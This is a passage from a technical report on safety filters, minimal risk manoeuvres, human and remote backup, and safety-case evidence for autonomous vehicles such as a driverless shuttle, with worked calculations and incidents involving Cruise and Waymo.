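The library required little computation. In the warehouse, increasing the flight directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8% to none and raised the average computing time from 13.5 to 23.4 ms. However, the guarantee is weaker than for the older filters, because each simulation covers only a few seconds (7.2 s in the hospital) and nothing ensures that a permitted command will still exist afterwards. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues can prove lasting safety only if every manoeuvre in the library is a proven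 backup and the conditions don't change.

### What a car may assume about other drivers

A filter for road traffic also needs a model of what other drivers will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed one in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It gives the minimum distance at which one vehicle may follow another:

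*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> is the speed of the rear vehicle and *v*<sub>f</sub> that of the front one. The formula assumes that the front vehicle brakes no harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The rear vehicle takes a time *ρ* to respond, accelerates at no more than *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder until it stops. The first three terms are the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping.

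Suppose the shuttle follows a car, both at 10 m/s. The shuttle responds in 0.5 s, might accelerate at 1 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s², while the car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 5 + 0.125 + 13.8 − 6.25, or about 12.7 m. If the gap is shorter than that, the shuttle has to brake. RSS has similar rules for vehicles side by side, for right of way and for places where something blocks the view.

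The main criticism is that the proof holds only if the values it assumes are correct. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it breaks the assumption about *b*<sub>max</sub>, and the shuttle runs into it at about 7 m/s despite having kept the minimum distance. Assuming more cautious values prevents such crashes but makes driving impractical. On a wet road where both vehicles can brake only half as hard, the minimum distance grows to about 20 m, and other drivers will move into a gap of that size. Koopman, Osyk and Weast made this argument in 2019, adding that slopes, bends and changes of surface during braking complicate the calculation.

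The developers reply that absolute safety is impossible. A car surrounded by traffic cannot protect itself against everything the others might do, so any usable model has to assume some limits on their behaviour. RSS at least makes these assumptions explicit, and regulators can then set the values. This is a good defence of having assumptions, but the shuttle still needs a way to determine how slippery the road is. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, each with its own values, so that a car has to keep the longest distances only where it needs them. The car must then correctly recognise which part it is in.

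### Where the guarantees end

Hsu and colleagues stress that a safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a system will not fail in a particular way. These conditions have to hold on the actual machine.

Model error undermines a filter just as it does a Simplex monitor. A barrier function that assumes dry-road braking makes the shuttle brake too late on a wet road. Engineers can design for the worst case, in which the shuttle can brake at only 2 m/s², by using *h* = *d* − *v*²/4 at all times. At 8 m/s and with *α* = 1, the shuttle then has to start slowing at 24 m instead of 16 m, even on dry roads.

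The state estimate can also be out of date. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so an action can be outdated before it starts. The shuttle's barrier function left out a 0.5 s delay. If that delay applies to its commands, the shuttle travels 4 m at 8 m/s before it responds. At 12 m, it has exactly enough room to stop if it brakes fully, but the filter requires only 2 m/s². The developers could correct this by applying the filter to the state predicted for half a second ahead.

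Brakes also need time to reach full force. If braking force builds up steadily over 0.4 s, the shuttle needs about 1.6 m more to stop from 8 m/s than a model with instant braking predicts. A barrier function has to include such limits, or it will require commands that the machine cannot carry out.

Finally, constraints can conflict. Suppose the shuttle must brake at 2 m/s² or more to avoid hitting a person ahead, but a rule to protect standing passengers limits braking to 1.5 m/s². No command satisfies both constraints, so the optimisation has no solution. Engineers usually rank the constraints and allow the filter to break the less important one at a penalty. The ranking is easy here, because a fall is usually less serious than being run over. It is much harder if the second constraint comes from a lorry following too closely to stop. When Policy Library CBF finds no permitted command, it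 carries out the manoeuvre with the largest remaining margin, but this is not guaranteed to be enough.

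## What should a system do when it cannot continue its task?

A safety filter adjusts commands so that a machine can continue its task, but some faults or conditions make continuing impossible. If the shuttle loses half its brakes or drives into snow that its operating domain excludes, it has to end the trip in a way that leaves passengers and bystanders acceptably safe. This end state is called the minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that reaches it is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

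According to *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the British standards body BSI defined the condition in January as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, and in June as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The later wording is easier to apply, because an engineer can check that a car has stopped but can hardly prove that no other state would have been safer. However, a car can be stable and stopped on a level crossing, where a train could hit it. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from a European taxonomy of automated driving, extends the aim to reducing the risk of a collision "or other loss", which could include a passenger falling ill in a locked vehicle. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) reads the definition from SAE, the engineering society behind the levels of driving automation, as covering both where a vehicle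 stops and what it does while stopped.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists the three cases in which German law requires a minimal risk manoeuvre: when the vehicle reaches a system limit, when a malfunction impairs autonomous driving, and when the vehicle reaches the edge of its operating range. On a strict reading of "system limit", a shuttle that is unsure how to pass a parked lorry would have to end its trip, even though it may only need advice from a remote operator.

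### Machines that cannot simply stop

Standing still is fairly safe for most road vehicles. Other machines need a different end state, and some must keep operating to stay in it.

| Machine | Usual fallback | What goes wrong if it switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Stop, preferably out of traffic | It rolls on without braking or steering |
| Drone | Return to base, or land at once | It falls |
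| Spacecraft | Safe mode: point the solar panels at the Sun, await commands | Its batteries run down and it loses contact |
| Ship working beside an oil platform | Hold position, or move clear | It drifts into the platform |
| Insulin pump | Deliver a preset background dose and raise an alarm | The patient gets no insulin |

A pump for type 1 diabetes normally delivers only fast-acting insulin, so the patient has little insulin in reserve and can become dangerously ill within hours if delivery stops. An overdose can be dangerous sooner. Delivering a preset background dose avoids both dangers until somebody can act on the pump's alarm.

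Safe mode suits a spacecraft because there is usually time to wait for engineers on Earth. NASA's New Horizons probe entered it on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, after two demanding tasks overloaded its main computer. Engineers restored normal operations by 7 July. Entering safe mode during the flyby would have lost observations that nobody could repeat. Mission designers therefore often make a spacecraft switch to backup equipment and continue during a manoeuvre such as entering orbit, because waiting would mean missing the planet.

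### Stopping in lane, pulling over or driving on

A car that cannot continue its trip can stop in several ways. *ISO 23793-1* (ISO, 2024) divides these minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The simplest lane stop is a straight stop, which needs brakes but no steering.

If the steering fails on a bend, braking in a straight line can still take the shuttle out of its lane. Gentle braking is more dangerous than full braking because the shuttle travels further before it stops. On a bend of radius *R*, a vehicle that brakes in a straight line over a distance *s* drifts outwards by about *s*²/(2*R*). From 10 m/s on a bend of 100 m radius, full braking takes 12.5 m and the shuttle drifts about 0.8 m. Braking at a gentler 2 m/s² takes 25 m and the shuttle drifts about 3.1 m, enough to put it in the oncoming lane or on the footpath.

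When the steering works, the shuttle can look for a better place to stop. Whether it should depends on how the risk of driving there compares with the risk of standing in the road. Suppose a recovery crew needs 20 minutes to arrive and 200 vehicles pass in that time. One driver in 100,000 would hit a shuttle stopped in the lane, and one in a million would hit it in a lay-by 150 m ahead. The depot, where nobody would hit it, is 1 km away.

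| Option | Chance of being hit while stopped | Extra driving with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 0.2% | None |
| Pull into the lay-by | 0.02% | 0.15 km |
| Continue slowly to the depot | About zero | 1 km |

If all crashes are equally harmful, driving to the lay-by is better than stopping in lane as long as the damaged shuttle's chance of crashing is below (0.2% − 0.02%)/0.15, or 1.2% per kilometre. Continuing to the depot instead of stopping in the lay-by removes only another 0.02% chance of a crash and adds 0.85 km of driving, so it is better only if the shuttle's chance of crashing is below about 0.024% per kilometre. A shuttle that has lost its long-range sensor but can still drive safely at 8 m/s, in the reduced operating domain calculated earlier, might meet that stricter limit, but one with failing brakes probably would not.

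The right response depends on the road as well as the fault. Stopping in the lane is far more dangerous on a fast road, so a longer drive to the shoulder is justified there. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match different degradations. The vehicle could then aim for the best condition it can reach with its remaining equipment, and move down the hierarchy if something else fails on the way.

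### Keeping the brakes and steering alive

A fail-safe system stops performing its function when a fault occurs, because stopping is safe. The air brakes of a train are the classic example. Air pressure keeps them released, so they engage if a pipe bursts. A fail-operational system must keep performing its function after a fault, at least until the machine reaches a safe state.

The shuttle's driving software can be fail-safe in the sense that it may stop driving for good, but the stop itself needs equipment that still works. If no person on board can brake or steer, each function the manoeuvre uses has to survive the fault that triggered it:

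- Braking needs a second actuator with its own controller, strong enough to stop the shuttle at the rate the manoeuvre assumes.
- Steering needs a second motor, or a motor with two separate sets of windings and electronics. Braking the wheels on one side harder than the other can give a weak substitute.
- Power needs two supplies and a switch that isolates them quickly, since a short circuit in one could otherwise drain the other.
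- Computing needs a second computer that can detect the first one's silence and complete the stop. It can follow a stopping path that the main computer stored before it failed, but needs working sensors if people or vehicles may move into that path.

How many of a vehicle's systems to duplicate depends on what it has to do after a fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that a vehicle needs different remaining capabilities to continue driving than it does to stop. For example, it needs brakes to stop in a straight line, but almost all of its systems to drive to the depot.

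The risk also depends on how long the system keeps operating after a fault. Suppose each of the shuttle's two braking channels fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other. The rate at which either one fails is then 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour. If the shuttle detects the failure and stops within 20 s, the probability that the remaining channel fails in that time is 10<sup>−5</sup> × 20/3,600, or about 5.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The shuttle therefore loses both channels about once in a trillion hours. Driving on for half an hour instead makes this 90 times as frequent, though still only about once in 10 billion hours.

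If one channel can be dead for 100 hours before anybody notices, the rate at which the shuttle loses both channels rises sharply, to once in 50 million hours, so the shuttle has to test the spare channel regularly. As with the shuttle's two detectors, failures with a common cause can be more frequent than independent failures of both channels. If 1% of one channel's failures also disable the other, the shuttle loses both about once in 10 million hours, however quickly it stops.

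A version of these requirements has long applied to ships that use computer-controlled thrusters to hold position. Under International Maritime Organization guidelines, a class 2 vessel must keep its position after any single failure of an active component, such as a generator or thruster. A class 3 vessel must also do so after fire or flooding in any one compartment, so designers must physically separate duplicate components.

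### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the driver may attend to something else but must take over on request. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The version in *UN Regulation No. 157* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2023) raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

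The fallback proceeds in steps:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must do so early enough to stop beforehand if the driver never responds. For a failure, it must do so as soon as it detects the failure.
2. Displays that the driver was using for other activities switch off, which UNECE included to prevent misunderstanding and misuse. The car keeps driving, and the warning intensifies within 4 s.
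3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than 10 s after the demand. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
4. The car slows with its hazard lights on, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder briefly as a warning to the driver, or after a severe failure.
5. Once it has stopped, it may not move off again without manual input.

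At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car covers 361 m during the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore has to issue the demand at least 524 m before the motorway ends. At 60 km/h, about 200 m is enough.

The ten seconds allowed for a takeover give the driver time to look up and understand the traffic, but the car must keep driving competently during that time after most faults. Including the time to brake to a stop from 130 km/h, its sensors, steering and brakes must work for about 19 s, so the car still needs a fail-operational design even though a human is nominally the backup.

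### The 2026 regulation

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in two parallel votes, one for each of two international agreements on vehicle standards. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Global Issues, 2026), while an official quoted in an AFP report in The Korea Herald expected January 2027. The later date fits the UN Regulation better, since the United Nations (2026) issued its formal notice on 30 July and countries normally have six months to object.

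The new text uses the term *mitigated* risk condition, a more modest claim than "minimal". *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the text distinguishes driving features that need a fallback user from features that don't. A feature that needs one must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is absent or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. The shuttle's software would be the kind that doesn't need a fallback user, so it would have to handle every fallback without anyone on board.

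The rules set out when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but leave the process and the end state largely to the manufacturer, according to a proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. UNECE's *ADS: Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026) records that a paragraph on how the two kinds of feature might differ in their fallbacks was dropped because the working group had not fully explored the differences.

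In May 2026, UNECE's *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) specified a fallback to a mitigated risk condition in two rows of an annex table and set a deceleration of 4 m/s². Regulation 157 uses the same figure, but that doesn't make it a ceiling for every fallback. The responsible working party adopted a revised version that month, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

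This flexibility is sensible, because a rule that always required stopping on the shoulder would be useless on a street without one. It also leaves a gap in what regulators learn. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) notes that this duty does not cover a vehicle that reaches one in an unsafe place, or that comes into conflict with others on the way. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stop location. A crash would presumably be reportable separately, but a shuttle's stop on a level crossing might not be if the shuttle was towed off in time.

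### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, travelling about 20 feet (6 m) and reaching 7 mph (11 km/h), according to the California DMV's suspension order of 24 October.

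According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA in November 2023, the car moved a second time because its collision detection software misclassified the impact as a side impact. The car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact rather than stay where it was.

Pulling over is a reasonable design for a scraped door, because a car left in the lane may be hit from behind. But the design depended on the car classifying the collision correctly, and on a side impact leaving nobody in the way of its next movement. On 2 October the car misclassified the collision, and the woman was under the car. This could happen without any part failing, and the pull-over itself worked as designed until the car stopped again.

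The possibility that somebody is under the car changes the choice between stopping in lane and pulling over. Suppose a car that stays in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit, and dragging a person is ten times as harmful as that collision. Even if pulling over removes the whole risk of being hit, it is the better choice only when the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it cannot reliably identify cannot establish that the chance is that low.

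Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars and changed the collision software so that they would remain stationary after an impact like the one on 2 October. It said the updated software would have kept the car still that day. The change means more blocked lanes, but it is meant to keep a car from moving over a person.

Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing would be unlikely to reveal such a rare event. An analyst could have found the problem by asking what happens if the car misclassifies an impact and then pulls over.

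### Conditions for an acceptable fallback

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to validate their strategy for operating outside the domain and demonstrate that the system satisfies it. A fallback needs its own hazard analysis because it moves the machine when something is already wrong. For the shuttle, the analysis would cover the manoeuvre from its trigger to the restart.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What the developers should require |
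|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A brief sensor error starts the manoeuvre, or a real fault starts it too late | Confirmation of the fault within the time the shuttle can spare |
| Choice of manoeuvre | The pull-over relies on the camera that has just failed | For each fault, a manoeuvre that uses only surviving equipment |
| Choice of place | The shuttle stops on a level crossing or blocks a fire station | No entry to such a place unless the shuttle can also clear it after a fault |
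| First movement | Somebody is beside or under the vehicle | No movement after a collision until the path and the underside are known to be clear |
| Standing still | The battery dies, the shuttle rolls downhill or the doors stay locked | A parking brake that holds without power, and doors that open by hand |
| Restart | The shuttle drives off with the same fault | Confirmation that the cause has gone |

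The last requirement already has a counterpart in law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* allows a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. Such a rule would have helped in the Cruise case only if the car's first stop had counted as the minimal risk condition, but the software treated it as an intermediate stop before the kerb.

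These requirements can conflict. A shuttle that hits something on a level crossing should not move until its underside is known to be clear, but it also should not stay where a train may come. The developers have to settle such cases in advance, for example by giving the shuttle a sensor under its floor and a direct link to the signaller. If no manoeuvre ends acceptably on some stretch of the route, they have to remove that stretch from the operating domain.

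## Can a person serve as the backup?

Many fallbacks rely on a person to take over or to confirm that the machine may continue. Whether that is realistic depends on what the person has to do, and people often confuse four roles with very different demands.

| Role | What the person does | Example | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Watches continuously and steps in without a request | Driver using Tesla's FSD | Sometimes under a second |
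| Fallback user | May do something else, but takes over on request | Driver of a car under UN Regulation 157 | About ten seconds |
| Remote driver | Steers and brakes over a data link | Tesla's robotaxi operators, at low speed | Reaction time plus the delay of the link |
| Remote assistant | Answers questions or suggests a path while the vehicle drives itself | Waymo's and Aurora's remote staff | As long as the vehicle can safely wait |

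### Five difficulties

Hawkins and colleagues say that handing over to a person is appropriate in many situations, but they list five difficulties. One is that handover takes time, because the person has to understand the situation as well as react to it.

Monitoring is dull work that people do badly over long periods. If the shuttle needed correcting once in 400 hours, a supervisor on board would work ten 40-hour weeks between interventions and might then have only one second to notice the next problem. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its supervisor had been looking away from the road.

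People who rarely intervene also get out of practice, yet the machine tends to hand over control in difficult or unusual situations, which demand the most skill. Airline pilots maintain their skills through formal certification, but Hawkins and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect this of the people who back up many autonomous systems.

A person can also create danger by overriding a machine that is behaving safely. If the shuttle slows for a child the operator has not noticed, the operator may think the shuttle is at fault and speed it up.

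The last difficulty is unclear authority. In *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, McDermid and Parsons (2023) give the example of a remote operator who mistakenly drives a vehicle at an obstacle, and the vehicle disobeys to avoid it. A control room and somebody on site with a hand-held controller may also give conflicting commands. They want each site to have procedures for such conflicts. Staff who clean or recharge the machine also need to be confident that its autonomy is switched off.

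### What the 35 seconds measured

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate handover time with a figure of about 35 s for a driver to stabilise an autonomous car's position in its lane. The figure comes from a driving-simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, which Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) describe in *Transition to manual*.

Researchers reported results for 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph speed limit. In one drive, the automation switched itself off after six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 s. The driver then had control for a minute before the automation could resume. For each 5 s of that minute, the researchers measured how much the car's lane position varied and how much the driver corrected the steering with small, quick movements.

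Both measures were low for the first 10 s, which Merat and colleagues interpret as a lag before drivers really resumed control. Both then rose sharply and settled after 35 to 40 s. Drivers had steadier control when the handover came at a predictable time. When looking away triggered the handover, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 s.

The 35 s is therefore the time from when the automation disengaged to when the driver's steering settled, not the driver's reaction time. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.1 km in that time. Unsettled steering does not necessarily lead to a crash, and the experiment did not measure how often drivers would have crashed.

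The ten seconds in Regulation 157 come before the driver takes control, so the driver may still steer unsteadily for some time afterwards.

Other experiments measured how soon drivers took control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, the car prompted 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. They took significantly longer if they had been reading a newspaper than if they had been monitoring the system. Times ranged from about 2 s to about 26 s, so an average is a poor basis for a deadline, and the study criticises designers for relying on means and medians.

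Simulators may make drivers look somewhat slower than they are. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers in a simulator and on a real motorway, and drivers were generally faster on the road. Faster takeovers can be worse, however. Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given 5 s of warning acted sooner than drivers given 7 s, but generally less well. These experiments are about a decade old, and drivers who use automation every day may behave differently.

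### Ten seconds on the shuttle

At 10 m/s, the shuttle covers 100 m during a ten-second takeover, nearly six times its stopping distance. It has to handle anything that happens in that time by itself. If nobody responds, it needs another 12.5 m to brake, so it has to request the takeover at least 112.5 m before the point it must not pass.

The shuttle can warn a person early enough to take over before the end of its approved route, which is on its map, but not before it reaches a pedestrian whom it may first detect at 17.5 m. Even a skilled person cannot be the backup for late detection, because the shuttle will have hit the pedestrian or stopped long before that person takes over.

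Slowing down helps a great deal. At 2 m/s, the shuttle covers only 20 m in ten seconds. If it has already stopped somewhere safe, the person can take as long as they need, which is the main advantage of remote assistance over a takeover at speed.

### Driving and advising over a data link

A remote driver sees a delayed picture, and the vehicle receives a delayed command. Suppose the link adds 0.25 s in each direction and the remote driver needs 1 s to react. At 10 m/s, the shuttle travels 15 m before it brakes and another 12.5 m while braking. The total is 27.5 m, compared with 17.5 m when the shuttle brakes by itself. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), the total with a remote driver is about 9 m.

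Tesla's remote operators may drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven American companies. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The companies that disclosed average one-way delays mostly gave figures between 100 and 300 ms, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gave a worst case of 500 ms.

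Remote assistance is less sensitive to delay because the vehicle still controls its own steering and brakes. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo puts its median one-way delay at about 150 ms for assistants in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. The difference hardly matters for a question that takes a person several seconds to answer. Waymo's cars can also reject the advice.

If the link fails, the vehicle must operate without human help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a driverless Aurora truck that gets no answer performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. McDermid and Parsons describe a common rule that allows a short loss of contact before the machine must act. For an aircraft, the safest action may be to continue to an intermediate landing site or even complete the mission.

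The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without help. The objection is sound, so a remote person can supplement an automatic fallback but not replace it.

A fast, reliable link doesn't stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer either. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, records that the car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

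The Markey report asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The NTSB places the assistant in Michigan, so a long overseas link is an unlikely explanation. More generally, the car requested help because it was uncertain about the bus, and its ability to reject unsafe advice gives little protection when the advice concerns something it cannot determine for itself.

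### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. According to the Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well at first, but the assistants became overloaded as the power cut continued into the evening.

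The delays also affected the emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo acknowledged stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

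Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistance process handles each car separately. Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars sent requests for help as designed, which supports his view, but making every car depend on the same group of people was also a design decision.

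### Why average demand is the wrong basis for staffing

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Human Progress reports that China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule it has since loosened. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo said that it plans staffing from records of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. This works as long as the cars need help at different times.

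Suppose a company runs 300 shuttles with ten assistants. Each shuttle asks for help once an hour, and an answer takes one minute on average, so about five assistants are busy at a time. If the requests are independent, only about 4% of them have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula.

Now the power fails, and every shuttle reaches a dark signal after three minutes of driving and sends a request for confirmation. Ten assistants can answer ten requests a minute, so they need 30 minutes to help all 300 shuttles once. Each half-hour, a shuttle drives for three minutes, waits for 26 and spends one being helped. At any moment, about 260 of the 300 shuttles are stopped in the street, waiting for an assistant.

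Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave each shuttle waiting 11 minutes at every stop. Even with perfectly spaced requests, the company would need 75 assistants to eliminate the wait. The dark signals act like a common-cause failure, because a single event makes all the shuttles need the same backup at once.

Reducing the number of requests is far more effective. If the shuttles sent a request at only one dark signal in 20, they would send about five a minute, no more than on a normal day.

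Waymo can now inform its whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals don't need to contact an assistant, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* adds that Waymo revised its procedures for power cuts and became better able to bring in staff during major incidents, but could not tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added.

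The first change removes most of the surge but also removes a check. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could drive off against an officer's signal. The software therefore has to detect whether someone is directing traffic at a dark junction.

A message about dark signals also won't help with every event that affects many cars at once. KQED reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

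### When a person is worth having

The best argument for human backup is that people, unlike runtime monitors, can understand situations that nobody specified. A person who sees a crowd kneeling around a fallen cyclist knows what has happened and that the shuttle should not squeeze past, even if no requirement mentions it. Interiano gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck benefits from human judgement.

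People can also manage what happens after a crash. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. The NTSB records that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. In the Cruise accident, by contrast, the car began to pull over on its own while the injured woman was underneath it.

How often remote assistants prevent harm is unknown. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers. Without counts of helpful and harmful answers, nobody can calculate how much safer the assistants make a fleet.

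The evidence supports using a person when the vehicle can stay safe for as long as the person might take to answer. The person also needs to see enough to judge. A remote assistant who relies on the shuttle's cameras will be blinded by the same low sun, so asking them to confirm that the road is clear adds little. The company also has to plan for many requests at once.

A street that a crew has closed without notice could meet these conditions for the shuttle. The shuttle stops short of the barrier, where it blocks neither the crossing nor the fire station, and requests a new route. If it gets no answer within two minutes, it goes back the way it came or parks. The developers would have to check that the street has room for this even when 20 other shuttles have stopped there.

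## How is it shown that a mitigation works?

Developers have to convince someone else that a backup will work, whether it is a person, a second sensor or a simple braking controller. They do so in the safety case, which Hawkins and colleagues build from claims supported by narrower claims or evidence. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Below it, at every level of the design, developers have to support a claim that potential hazardous failures "are acceptably managed".

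The claim that a single mitigation works consists of four smaller claims. The table applies them to a proximity sensor that can brake the shuttle when the camera detects a pedestrian late.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developers identified the deviation correctly | Hazard analysis; recordings of late detections | The camera was on time, and the planning software reacted late |
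| The mitigation is in place | Inspection of the wiring and software on every shuttle | A mechanic left one sensor unplugged |
| The mitigation is sufficient | Tests with people or dummies in the shuttle's path | The sensor's range is enough at 5 m/s but not at 10 m/s |
| The mitigation adds no new hazard | Repeated hazard analysis; a count of needless stops | The shuttle brakes hard for blowing leaves and passengers fall |

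Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate argument for confidence in the main inputs to the safety case, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. A perfect test record is weak evidence of safety if that list is incomplete. They leave open what "sufficiently safe" means, and warn that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent conventional one. An autonomous vehicle that is safer than human drivers may therefore still not count as sufficiently safe.

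### What each kind of evidence can support

A mathematical proof covers every case within its model, including cases nobody would think to test, but it does not show that the model matches the machine. Jäger and colleagues proved that a delivery robot would stay within 1 m of its path, but it strayed more than 11 m in one real test.

Fault injection tests the machine itself. Engineers deliberately cause a fault and check the response, for example by disconnecting the shuttle's lidar or delaying a brake command by 0.3 s. The share of faults that the mitigation handles is its coverage, *c*. If faults occur at a rate *λ*, unhandled faults occur at

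*λ*(1 − *c*).

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and coverage is 99%, the shuttle meets an unhandled fault about once in a million hours. This estimate is reliable only if the injected faults represent those that occur in operation. Engineers who disconnect the camera a hundred times may conclude that the shuttle always detects a failed camera, but a check that images arrive on time will miss a camera that freezes and keeps sending its last picture.

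Simulation lets engineers run thousands of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. However, a simulated camera may cope with low sun better than the real one. Engineers can check for such differences by running some of the same situations on a test track. If the simulated shuttle stops in 17.5 m and the real one needs 19 m, they have to correct the simulation before they rely on its other results.

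Track tests use the real brakes, sensors and delays, with a soft dummy as the pedestrian. They are slow, and engineers choose the situations. Only field data include unplanned situations, but dangerous ones are rare and engineers cannot repeat them under controlled conditions.

### Testing a monitor on rare demands

Engineers use the term "demand" for a situation in which a mitigation has to act. Suppose the shuttle's learned detector misses a pedestrian in the shuttle's path once in 1,000 hours. If a monitor meant to catch these misses has run for 1,000 hours without an accident, it has faced only about one demand, so ordinary driving is a very slow way to test it.

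To test a mitigation, engineers create situations in which it has to act. They can place a pedestrian dummy on a track or replay a recorded drive, and in either case delete the pedestrian from the learned detector's output while the monitor still receives the raw sensor data. Bansal and colleagues did something similar when they recorded driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

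Deleting pedestrians at random from the detector's output makes the test too easy. The real detector mostly misses people who are hard to detect, such as those half hidden by a van, and the monitor may miss the same people. It could catch 9,999 out of 10,000 ordinary pedestrians but far fewer of those the detector misses. A better test uses situations in which the learned detector actually failed, and variations on them.

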